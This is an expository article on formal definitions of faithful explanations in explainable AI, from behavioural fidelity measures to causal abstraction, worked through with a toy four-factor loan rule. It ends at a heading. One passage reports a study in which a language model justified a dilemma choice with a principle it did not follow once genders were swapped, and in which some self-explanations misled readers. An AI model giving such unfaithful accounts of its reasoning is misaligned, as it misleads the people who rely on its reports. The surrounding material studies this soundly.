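# Formal definitions of faithfulness and interpretability for explanations of AI decisions

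## What a definition of a faithful explanation relates

An explanation of an AI decision gives information about a model to someone who is affected by its output or works with it. For example, an applicant whose loan is rejected by a bank's software may get a list of reasons, and a doctor whose patient is rated high-risk by a clinical model may see which measurements counted most. Researchers in explainable AI call an explanation faithful when it is accurate about the model. Formal definitions try to make faithfulness a condition that people can check, but they differ on what the explanation has to be accurate about: the model's outputs, the computation that produces them, or whatever a reader needs to predict what the model will do.

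Related definitions concern interpretability, the extent to which a given user can understand or reproduce a model's inferences. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines what it takes for a function to be interpretable to a particular user.

The vocabulary is not settled. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the field's mathematical definitions and found papers using the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. For example, "robustness" in one paper is "stability" or even "fidelity" in another. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some writers take interpretability to be a precondition of explainability, some reverse the order, and some use the two words interchangeably.

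### Model, explanation, recipient

A definition represents the model as a decision function *f*, which maps each input to the model's decision. If *x* describes an applicant, *f*(*x*) is the decision to approve or deny. The function leaves out how the model works internally, so two programs that return the same decision for every possible input have the same decision function, even if one is a neural network and the other a set of if-statements.

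Subhash and colleagues treat the explanation *e* as the information that passes from the model to the user. It may concern the whole model or a single decision. If it concerns a single decision, it depends on the input *x* as well as on *f*.

The recipient is the person, or the other system, who receives *e*, and usually has some prior knowledge. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) represent this knowledge as a set of candidate functions. The recipient knows that the decision function is in the set, and an explanation may rule out some candidates. In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) present a framework called Bayesian Teaching. Here the recipient holds a probability distribution over what the model might be doing, and an explanation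 succeeds to the degree that it shifts this distribution in the desired direction.

The recipient assigns each candidate *g* a probability *p*(*g*) of being the model's decision function. The recipient's probability that the model will deny applicant *x* is the sum of *p*(*g*) over all candidates *g* that deny *x*, and a recipient who has to guess picks the more likely decision. After the recipient receives the explanation *e*, *p*(*g*) becomes *p*(*g* | *e*).

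This is an idealisation. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, point out that a person's approximation of a model is a theoretical construct that exists only in that person's head, so experimenters have to infer it from answers to questions such as "what would the model decide here?"

### A loan rule small enough to check by hand

Real credit models take many inputs. A toy model with four yes/no factors is enough to compare the definitions by calculation:

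- A: high debt
- B: short credit history
- C: missed payments
- D: many recent applications

The model denies a loan when (A and B) or (C and D), and approves it otherwise. The four factors A, B, C and D give 16 possible profiles. Four profiles contain both A and B, four contain both C and D, and the profile with all four factors is in both groups, so the model denies 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 profiles. The applicant whose decision needs explaining has all four factors. If a measure of faithfulness requires a number instead of a decision, denial counts as 1 and approval as 0.

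The same rule has a second form: deny when (A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D). Each bracket contains one factor from the pair A and B and one from the pair C and D, so all four brackets hold for an applicant with either complete pair. An applicant with neither complete pair lacks at least one factor from each, and the bracket made up of two missing factors fails. The two forms therefore deny exactly the same seven profiles. A program that follows the first form checks for a complete pair, while a program that follows the second checks four either-or conditions and denies only if all four hold.

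The recipient knows only that the model sorts the four factors into two pairs and denies anyone with a complete pair. The factors can be paired in three ways (AB with CD, AC with BD, or AD with BC), and the recipient assigns each a probability of one third.

| Factors the applicant has | Number of profiles | AB with CD (the model) | AC with BD | AD with BC | Recipient's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
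| none or one | 5 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| only A and B, or only C and D | 2 | deny | approve | approve | approve (wrong) |
| only A and C, or only B and D | 2 | approve | deny | approve | approve |
| only A and D, or only B and C | 2 | approve | approve | deny | approve |
| three or four | 5 | deny | deny | deny | deny |

The three candidates agree on ten profiles, because no pair can be complete with at most one factor and at least one pair must be complete with three or more. The recipient predicts all ten correctly. For each of the six profiles with exactly two factors, one candidate denies and two approve, so the recipient puts the probability of denial at one third and guesses "approve". That guess is right for four of the six and wrong for the two that the model denies. The recipient therefore predicts 14 of the 16 profiles correctly, and by symmetry the count would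 be the same whichever pairing were true.

All three candidates deny an applicant with all four factors, so the recipient learns nothing from the denial alone and still gives each pairing a probability of one third. Any improvement on 14 has to come from an explanation.

### What an explanation can look like

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as a vector with one entry per feature. For the applicant with all four factors, any method that treats interchangeable factors alike must give A, B, C and D the same score, because the rule favours none of them.

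A rationale names a subset of the features, such as A and B, as the reasons for the decision, without scoring them. People often make a rationale from an attribution by keeping the few features with the highest scores. This procedure fails for the loan rule because all four features have equal scores. Six pairs are possible, and the model uses only two of them.

A rule, such as "deny whenever an applicant has high debt and a short credit history", states a condition under which a decision follows. A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the original. "Deny anyone with three or more factors" is a surrogate for the loan rule, and it agrees with the model on 14 of 16 profiles. The table shows that the recipient was already guessing exactly this, so a surrogate can match a model quite well without telling its reader anything new.

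A circuit-level account describes the part of a network's computation that produces its behaviour on a task. If a network had learned the loan rule, the account might identify one internal unit that detects A with B, another that detects C with D, and a third that responds when either of the first two is active. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) describes how researchers test such accounts by removing or manipulating the identified structure to find out how much it matters.

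Language models can also write their own explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes free-text explanations of a prediction from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model produces before it answers. Both are model outputs, and their form does not guarantee any connection to what produced the decision.

### Three relations

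Faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the model. It doesn't depend on the outside world or, at least on the ordinary understanding of the word, on who receives the explanation. If people with high debt and short credit histories repaid their loans as reliably as everyone else, the bank's rule would be a poor one, but an explanation that reported it correctly would still be faithful. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) applies the point to science, where a correct report of the features a model relies on does not establish that the phenomenon under study has that structure. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also distinguish "explanation accuracy" from "decision accuracy". A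 system can make the right decision with a wrong explanation of how it did so, or the reverse.

The interpretability of an explanation is a relation between the explanation and its recipient. Phillips and colleagues' "meaningful" principle requires the intended recipient to understand the explanation, but explicitly does not require the explanation to be correct. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) define explainability as reasoning applied to transparent insights into a model, which the recipient interprets using their own background knowledge. They use decision trees of different sizes to illustrate that a transparent model does not by itself lead to understanding. Interpretability can also conflict with accuracy, because a detailed explanation may reflect the system's processing well but be useless to a lay reader, while a short, readable one leaves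 things out.

Finally, understanding is a relation between the model and the beliefs that the recipient ends up with. Chen and colleagues measure it by the distance between the model's function and the person's approximation of it. In the loan example, the function and the approximation differ on two of the 16 profiles before any explanation, and on none once the recipient knows the pairing. The explanation affects this measure only through the beliefs it produces.

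*Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) describes a formal pattern that sets a weaker condition on beliefs. Someone observes a phenomenon that their own model and beliefs cannot account for, and an explanation is something that justifies the phenomenon when added to those beliefs. On a strict reading, the loan recipient has nothing that needs explaining, because all three pairings already imply the denial. The recipient can account for the denial and still mispredict two other decisions.

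An explanation can also satisfy one of these relations and fail another. The statement "the model denies applicants who have all four factors" is true of the model and easy to understand, but the recipient already knew it. Günther and colleagues regard this as a loophole in existing notions of faithfulness, since an explanation method could satisfy them by producing only correct trivialities. A complete printout of a network's parameters is as accurate as an account can be, but it changes almost no one's beliefs about what the network will decide.

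*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they learn when to rely on the model and perform better at their task, even though the highlights always misrepresent what the model used. The users better understand when the model errs, which Chen and colleagues treat as separate from understanding the model's decisions.

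Some definitions combine several requirements. Merry and colleagues call a model explainable if some explanation of it is accurate to the model, uses language that its audience understands, and meets its purpose. This is a sensible standard for a finished product but less convenient for measurement, because a failure could come from any of the three requirements.

### Faithful and plausible

Confusing faithfulness with plausibility has caused the most trouble. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that many papers conflated the two or did not specify which they were evaluating. Their example is a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and then used to explain another model's decisions. Because it is trained to produce what people would write, its explanations will tend to be plausible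 but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

In the loan case, a letter giving low income as the reason for the denial would convince most applicants, but it cannot be faithful under any definition because the model has no income input.

Recent language models provide less artificial examples. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the genders were swapped, it swerved. The stated principle sounds plausible, but someone who took it at face value would have predicted the second answer wrongly. Across 18 models, between 5 and 15 per cent of self-explanations misled all five of the AI systems that read them into a wrong prediction. Self-explanations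 still improved predictions on average, so the problem is telling good explanations from bad ones, and plausibility is little help with that.

How much this matters depends on who relies on the explanation. An applicant may want to know how the model decides, and especially whether it made a mistake, in order to appeal. In some places the law entitles applicants to reasons. A clinician mainly wants the right diagnosis and uses the explanation to check whether the model relied on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to trust the model's diagnosis for the wrong reasons. An auditor has to determine whether the model's decisions comply with the rules. Jacovi and Goldberg add the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation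 may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

A warning to be faithful does not give any of these people a way to check faithfulness. In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in the literature, only tests that differed from paper to paper. They also doubted that an explanation could be completely faithful, since it simplifies and so loses information, and they asked for definitions that allow degrees of faithfulness. More measures have appeared since then, but they have not converged. Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so an auditor's choice of measure partly determines the verdict. On their account, faithfulness is a common but "incompletely specified" relation between explanation and model, and each measure fills in the missing parts differently.

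The usual informal definition, that a faithful explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, is missing one of those parts. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them. Two programs for the loan rule reach the same decision on all 16 profiles, but the first looks for a complete pair and the second runs four either-or checks. If "reasoning" means the decision function, the two programs have the same reasoning, and an explanation faithful to one is faithful to the other. If it means the steps of the computation, an explanation that describes a search for complete pairs is faithful only to the first.

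## Faithfulness as agreement with what the model does

On the behavioural view, an explanation is faithful if it agrees with the model's decisions, however the model arrives at them.

There is a strong case for this view. Decisions are what affect people. If the bank replaced one of the two programs for the loan rule with the other, no applicant would get a different answer. Outsiders can also test behaviour without seeing the bank's code. An auditor can submit profiles and record the decisions, and four submissions are enough to check the claim that the model denies everyone with high debt and a short credit history. Finally, an explanation that matches the decision function on all 16 profiles leaves nothing about the decisions unexplained. It shows directly whether the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payments, and whether a single factor ever leads to a denial.

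Few explanations match a real model on every input, so a definition has to measure partial agreement. Many explanations also don't specify decisions. For example, a score of 0.25 for high debt is not yet a prediction about any applicant. Shanklin and colleagues separate three choices in a behavioural definition: which inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number.

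### Surrogates and neighbourhoods

A surrogate makes decisions of its own, so it is easy to compare with the model. The evaluator picks a set of inputs around the one in question, called the neighbourhood, and counts how often the surrogate *g* agrees with the model *f*:

fidelity(*g*) = share of inputs *x′* in the neighbourhood for which *g*(*x′*) = *f*(*x′*)

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) calls this proportion the F-score and also counts outputs that are nearly equal. The researchers showed 22 students and 22 doctors hypothetical image classifiers with very high or very low F-scores. For chest X-rays, the doctors' trust depended on whether the highlighted regions fitted medical knowledge. The students' trust tended to follow the F-score, although not all results for laypeople were statistically significant.

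Suppose the neighbourhood of the loan applicant with all four factors contains the five profiles with at most one factor removed. The model denies all five, so the surrogate "deny everyone" has a fidelity of 1. If the neighbourhood also includes profiles with two factors removed, its fidelity falls to 7/11, and over all 16 profiles it is 7/16. The surrogate "deny anyone with three or more factors" has fidelities of 5/5, 9/11 and 14/16 on the same three sets of profiles.

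A scorecard is a more natural surrogate for a credit model. It assigns points to each factor and denies anyone whose total reaches a threshold. But no scorecard can reproduce the loan rule. The model denies applicants who have only A and B, or only C and D, so each of these pairs must reach the threshold, and the four factors must total at least twice the threshold. But the model approves applicants who have only A and C, or only B and D, so each of these pairs must fall below the threshold, and the same four factors must total less than twice the threshold.

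The best possible scorecard therefore matches 15 of the 16 profiles. One such scorecard gives two points each for A and B, one point each for C and D, and has a threshold of 4. Its only error is to approve applicants with just C and D. This error matters to the applicant with all four factors. According to the scorecard, clearing the high debt and building up a longer credit history would bring the total down to 2 and secure the loan, but the model would still deny it.

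Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, define the best surrogate for a given neighbourhood:

*g*\* = the *g* in *G* with the lowest expected loss ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, ξ), for ξ drawn from *Z*

Here *G* is a class of simple models, *x*₀ is the input, *Z* is a distribution of changes ξ to that input, and the loss ℓ measures how far *g* is from *f*. They prove that eight popular attribution methods all fit a linear model in this way and differ only in the neighbourhood *Z* and the loss ℓ. One of them is LIME, which switches features off in random combinations and fits a linear model to the outputs of *f*. Each method's attribution scores are the weights of its linear model, so these attributions are surrogates too.

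This leads to what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let *d* be the smallest maximum loss over all inputs that any member of *G* achieves. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its maximum loss is at least *d*. This is because every member of *G* has a loss of at least *d* on some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that contains that input. For the loan rule, a linear score must be off by at least 1/2 on one of the profiles AB, CD, AC and BD, for the same reason that no scorecard works, so *d* is 1/4 with squared error.

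The theorem is trivial when *G* contains the model itself, because *d* is then zero. For example, a list with the two rules "deny if A and B" and "deny if C and D" reproduces the loan model exactly. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju use this exception as a test for choosing a method, which should be able to recover the model if the model belongs to the simple class. The theorem also guarantees only that some bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood might contain no applicant anyone cares about. But it does mean a claim of high fidelity is incomplete without the neighbourhood it applies to.

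### Attributions as predictions of change

Another way to test an attribution is to treat it as a prediction of how the output will change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as the expected squared gap between the predicted and the observed change:

infidelity(φ) = expected value of [ *I*·φ − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) ) ]²

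The perturbation *I* lists how much to subtract from each feature, and the evaluator chooses the distribution from which *I* is drawn. The product *I*·φ is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its feature's score in φ. In the loan example, the predicted effect of removing A and C is the sum of their scores. Lower infidelity is better.

Shapley values are a common choice of scores. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players. To calculate them for the loan applicant, start with a reference applicant who has no factors, add the four factors one at a time, and credit each factor with the change in output when it is added. A factor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In general, for *n* features:

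φᵢ = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where |*S*| is the number of features in *S* and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. Adding A turns an approval into a denial if the factors already present are B alone, B and C, or B and D. Each of these sets has a weight of 1/12, so A's value is 1/4. By symmetry, B, C and D also get 1/4.

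These scores predict the effects of removing factors as follows.

| Factors removed | Number of ways | Predicted drop | Actual drop | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one | 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 |
| A and B, or C and D | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| one from each pair | 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| any three | 4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/16 |
| all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all 15 removals are equally likely, the infidelity is 2/15, or about 0.13. Each factor has a score of 1/4, but removing any one of them changes nothing because the other pair is still complete. Clearing the debt alone would therefore not help an applicant, even though its score of 1/4 could suggest that it would help a little.

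The scores with the lowest infidelity depend on the distribution of removals. If the evaluator removes only single factors, scores of zero are perfect. If the evaluator always removes all four, any scores that add up to 1 are perfect. If all 15 removals are equally likely, the best score for each factor is 0.3, with an infidelity of 0.12. More generally, Yeh and colleagues prove that several established methods minimise infidelity, each for its own choice of perturbations. Shapley values do so under one particular distribution of removals, and the model's gradient does so in the limit of tiny changes to single features.

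### What an attribution cannot establish

Shapley values also depend on the reference. If the reference applicant has high debt and no other factor, the values for the applicant with all four factors are 0 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/6 each for C and D. The model and the decision have not changed, but a short credit history now looks four times as important as missed payments.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on attribution methods that compare an input with a reference and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP, a family of methods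 based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradients along a path from the reference to the input.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the denial score rises or falls when debt increases slightly. The user sees only the attribution and chooses between these two hypotheses, possibly with some randomness. Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the user's lowest probability of being right across all models for which the first hypothesis holds, and sensitivity is the lowest across all models for which the second holds. A user who ignored the attribution and flipped a fair coin would get 1/2 on each. No way of reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum of the two.

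A model whose only feature is debt shows why. Completeness requires the score for debt to equal the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference. Suppose the output is 0 at the reference and 1 at the applicant's level of debt. As debt moves from the reference to the applicant's level, one model's output may rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises to 1.2 and then falls back to 1. Debt gets a score of 1 in both models, but a little more debt raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

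The theorem assumes that features vary continuously around the input, with some of the reference inputs lying outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the same local behaviour with many different behaviours elsewhere, which is usually true of neural networks of moderate size. The loan rule has only yes/no inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the same mistakes can occur. For an applicant with only A and B, measured against a reference applicant with only A, high debt gets a score of 0 even though removing it would turn the denial into an approval. Bilodeau and colleagues found this kind of inference in a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measured outcome.

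The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so attribution methods may work better on trained models. However, the same paper reports failures on average over a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. As exceptions, it notes that most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly and that the gradient is reliable for infinitesimally small changes.

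Assumptions about the model also matter for gradients. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a gradient at one input is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a polynomial. For any finite set of other inputs and any pattern of decisions on them, some polynomial fits both the pattern and the gradient. The gradient becomes informative if it is bounded and can change only gradually, because a short enough step in its direction must then raise the output.

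*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. Equally good models can rely on correlated features to different degrees. If one model relies more on debt and another more on missed payments, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of the models. The result matters less to an applicant who wants an explanation only of the model the bank uses and does not need stability across other models.

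Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For the loan applicant, one query shows what the model decides without the high debt. This fits the behavioural view well, but it leaves unclear why anyone who can run the model would need an attribution.

### Keeping and removing the named features

A rationale has no scores from which to predict a change. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that give reasons for their answers, instead run the model on the named words alone and then on the text without them:

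sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

Here *r* is the rationale and *m* is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the named words are enough to support the answer, and a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the probability falls when those words are removed. For the loan applicant with all four factors, removed factors count as absent.

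| Rationale | Decision with only these factors | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Decision without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | 1 | deny | 0 |
| A and B | deny | 0 | deny | 0 |
| A and C | approve | 1 | approve | 1 |
| A, B and C | deny | 0 | approve | 1 |

The two criteria can conflict, since the rationale "A and B" is better on sufficiency and "A and C" is better on comprehensiveness. Subhash and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as a check for false positives, features that the explanation names although they don't matter. The last row shows that this check is imperfect, because removing A and C is already enough to reverse the decision, but adding B to the rationale doesn't worsen the score. A rationale with all four factors would also get perfect scores on both measures, so some limit on length is necessary.

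DeYoung and colleagues either set the limit at the average length of the rationales that people marked for the same dataset, or average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. They tested attention weights, which are the numbers by which a network weights the words it reads, and LIME's scores. On film reviews, attention weights agreed better with human rationales (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME did better on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Someone who chose between the two by their agreement with human rationales would have picked the less faithful method, at least by this measure. DeYoung and colleagues describe how best to measure faithfulness as an open question.

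### Explanations that apply to other inputs

Many explanations cite a property that other inputs also have. If an image classifier answers "savannah" because the picture contains a zebra, one would expect the same answer for other pictures with zebras. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn this expectation into two measures:

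sufficiency(*x*) = probability that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), given that the property cited for *x* also holds for *x′*

consistency(*x*) = probability that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), given that *x′* receives the same explanation as *x*

The other input *x′* comes from the distribution of inputs that the model receives in practice. If all 16 loan profiles are equally common, the explanation "A is present" has a sufficiency of 5/8, because A is present in eight profiles and the model denies five of them. The explanation "A and B are present" has a sufficiency of 1, because the model denies all four profiles that contain both.

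Consistency can be high merely because an explanation reveals the model's output. Suppose the bank cites high debt in every denial letter to an applicant with high debt, but never mentions debt when it approves a loan. Everyone who receives this explanation has been denied, so its consistency is 1, even though its sufficiency is still 5/8. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency for a similar reason. Its scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so inputs with the same scores must have the same output.

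Sufficiency also depends on who applies. If factors B, C and D each occur independently with probability *p*, the sufficiency of "A is present" is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*². That is about 0.11 when the factors are rare (*p* = 0.1) and 0.98 when they are common (*p* = 0.9), while the sufficiency of "A and B are present" is always 1. Dasgupta and colleagues found that consistency also varies with the population. They split a census dataset into two populations, one with about 90 per cent low earners and the other almost balanced. Anchors, a rule-based method, had the highest consistency in the first (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885). An auditor therefore cannot assume that a score from one bank's customers will hold for another's.

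Behaviour can also be harder to test than the case for the behavioural view suggests. If an explanation highlights every word of a text, both measures are 1 by definition. But no two texts in the experiment received the same explanation, so there was nothing to compare and the estimates were 0. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this problem can be unavoidable. Two explanation methods can give identical explanations on every finite sample, with probability 1, although one has perfect scores and the other has scores of 0.5.

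### Reasons that guarantee the decision

The logical version requires a guarantee instead of a high probability. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal subset of the input's features that guarantees the decision. The decision stays the same whatever values the other features take, and dropping any feature from the subset would remove that guarantee. The applicant with all four factors has exactly two sufficient reasons, {A, B} and {C, D}. The set {A, B, C} also guarantees a denial, but it is not minimal because C is unnecessary.

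The same paper defines necessary reasons, which are minimal sets of features that can be changed to reverse the decision. For the loan applicant these are {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. They correspond to the four brackets in the second form of the rule, while the sufficient reasons correspond to the two pairs in the first form. Both lists depend only on the decision function, so they are the same whichever form the bank's program uses.

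A sufficient reason need not appear in the rule as written. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that answers yes when (X and Z) or (Y and not Z). An input with X, Y and Z has two sufficient reasons, {X, Z} and {X, Y}. The second is sufficient because an input with both X and Y gets a yes whether or not Z holds. Some algorithms miss this second reason. Missing it would matter if Z were a protected characteristic such as sex, because {X, Y} shows that the decision would have been the same with or without Z.

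*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out that a single decision may have exponentially many sufficient reasons. If a bank denied anyone with at least one factor from each of ten pairs, the denial of an applicant with all 20 factors would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons. The paper suggests working instead with the "complete reason", a single formula that combines them all. For the original loan applicant, this is (A and B) or (C and D).

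Checking a guarantee is also harder than estimating a probability. Checking {A, B} takes four queries, one for each combination of C and D. With 50 yes/no features and a reason that names five, it would take 2⁴⁵ queries, or about 35 trillion. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) avoids these queries by translating the model into logical constraints and using an automated reasoner to find minimal explanations. This provides guarantees that sampling cannot, but it requires a formal description of the model. An outside auditor who can only submit inputs may therefore be unable to check the definition, even though it depends only on the model's behaviour.

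### Inputs the model never saw

Several of these measures involve removing features, which can create inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's confidence drops when half the words of a film review are removed, that may be because the text is now strange, not because the missing words were important. Shanklin and colleagues mention this as a known problem for evaluations of faithfulness. Subhash and colleagues describe attacks that exploit it by choosing the perturbations so that LIME and SHAP miss features the model relies on.

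The problem is less serious when absence is a normal value, as in the loan model, where an applicant without high debt is an ordinary input. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches instead of scattered pixels, since the surrounding pixels reveal most of what a single missing pixel would have shown. They also suggest adding random noise to the reference so that the result doesn't depend on one exact choice of reference.

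A more drastic solution is to remove the features from the training data and retrain the model, as the ROAR procedure does. The new model is then trained on inputs that lack those features, but it is a different model and may rely on different features. If high debt and a short credit history always occurred together in the training data, a model retrained without debt could use credit history instead and make the same decisions. Debt would then seem unimportant, even if the original model required both.

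The evaluator could also consider only realistic inputs, as Dasgupta and colleagues do. Suppose A always occurs with B among the bank's applicants, and C always occurs with D. Then "deny anyone with high debt or missed payments" agrees with the model on every applicant the bank has seen, and "A is present" has a sufficiency of 1. The rule is good enough for predicting decisions about similar applicants. But an applicant with A and B might want to know whether a longer credit history would be enough to get the loan. High debt would then be the only factor left, and the bank has never seen an applicant like that. The model would approve the loan, but the simpler rule would deny it.

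## Faithfulness as agreement with how the model computes

On the mechanistic view, a faithful explanation must describe the computation that produces the model's decisions, not just predict those decisions correctly.

The best argument for this view is that two systems can agree on every tested input and still give different outputs on other inputs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built 600 networks that decide whether a sequence of ten numbers is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. The networks implement six hand-written algorithms, and all of them are at least 96 per cent accurate. Some of the algorithms sort the sequence and check the result. Others only check for duplicates, which is sufficient because ten different numbers between 1 and 10 must be a permutation. If 11 became a possible input, an algorithm that only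 checks for duplicates would accept the numbers 2 to 11, while one that sorts the sequence and compares the result with 1 to 10 would reject them.

A defender of the behavioural view could treat this sequence as one more input to test, but could not do the same with a modification to a program. The two programs for the loan rule already agree on all 16 profiles, so there are no further inputs to test. Nobody could predict from the decision function that deleting a check would affect them differently. If the bank deletes the check "A and B" from the pair program, which looks for a complete pair, the number of denied profiles falls from seven to four. If it deletes "A or C" from the either-or program, which runs the four either-or checks, the number rises to eight, because an applicant with only B and D now meets all the remaining conditions.

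Someone who asks why the model denied a loan may therefore want to know about the computation as well as its results. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), an explanation identifies what made a difference to an outcome and answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On the behavioural view, these questions are about changes to the inputs, while the mechanistic view also includes changes to the values inside the model.

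A complete printout of a network's parameters would describe its computation but help few people understand it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) instead looks for algorithms that are simpler than the network but are not "just-so" stories unrelated to its internal workings. A definition of faithfulness therefore has to specify when a simple algorithm correctly simplifies a complicated one, which causal abstraction attempts to do.

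### Causal abstraction, step by step

The first step is to write both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. The pair program's variables are the four factors, the two intermediate values "A and B" and "C and D", and the decision. Running the program means setting the factors, then computing the intermediate values and the decision.

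An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant, leaves everything earlier in the computation unchanged, and lets everything later follow from the new value. For example, if "A and B" is set to true for an applicant with no factors, the pair program denies the loan, even though the applicant has neither high debt nor a short credit history.

An alignment map connects the algorithm and the network. In the simplest version, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a group of variables in the network, and a function translates the group's values into a value of the algorithm's variable. The groups cannot overlap, but some of the network's variables can belong to no group.

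Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a small network that must classify two pairs of numbers as alike if the numbers are equal in both pairs or different in both. Two of its units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). If the first two inputs are equal, both units are zero, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. Neither unit is enough alone, so the algorithm's variable "the first two inputs are the same" corresponds to both units together, and the translation sets it to true when their values are equal.

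The test is whether interventions have matching effects. Let *L* be the network, *H* the algorithm and *i* an intervention on the network. Let τ translate the network's values into the algorithm's values, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω translates,

τ( Run(*L* after *i*) ) = Run( *H* after ω(*i*) )

The equation requires two procedures to give the same result. On the left side, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the outcome. On the right side, the researcher translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm with it. When there is no intervention, the equation requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs, so this definition includes a behavioural requirement as a special case.

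Researchers usually take the new value from another input. They run the network on a source input, copy the activations that correspond to one of the algorithm's variables, and paste them into a run on a base input. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interchange interventions on which the outputs agree.

Trained networks seldom keep each of an algorithm's variables in its own group of neurons. For the task with two pairs, Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers could not align groups of neurons in a trained network with the obvious algorithm, which compares the inputs within each pair and then compares the results. They succeeded after rotating the space of a layer's activations. A more general alignment map is therefore an invertible function φ that expresses a layer's activations in new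 coordinates. To intervene, the researcher applies φ, replaces one part of the result, applies the inverse of φ and runs the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's on as many interventions as possible.

### Testing the two loan programs

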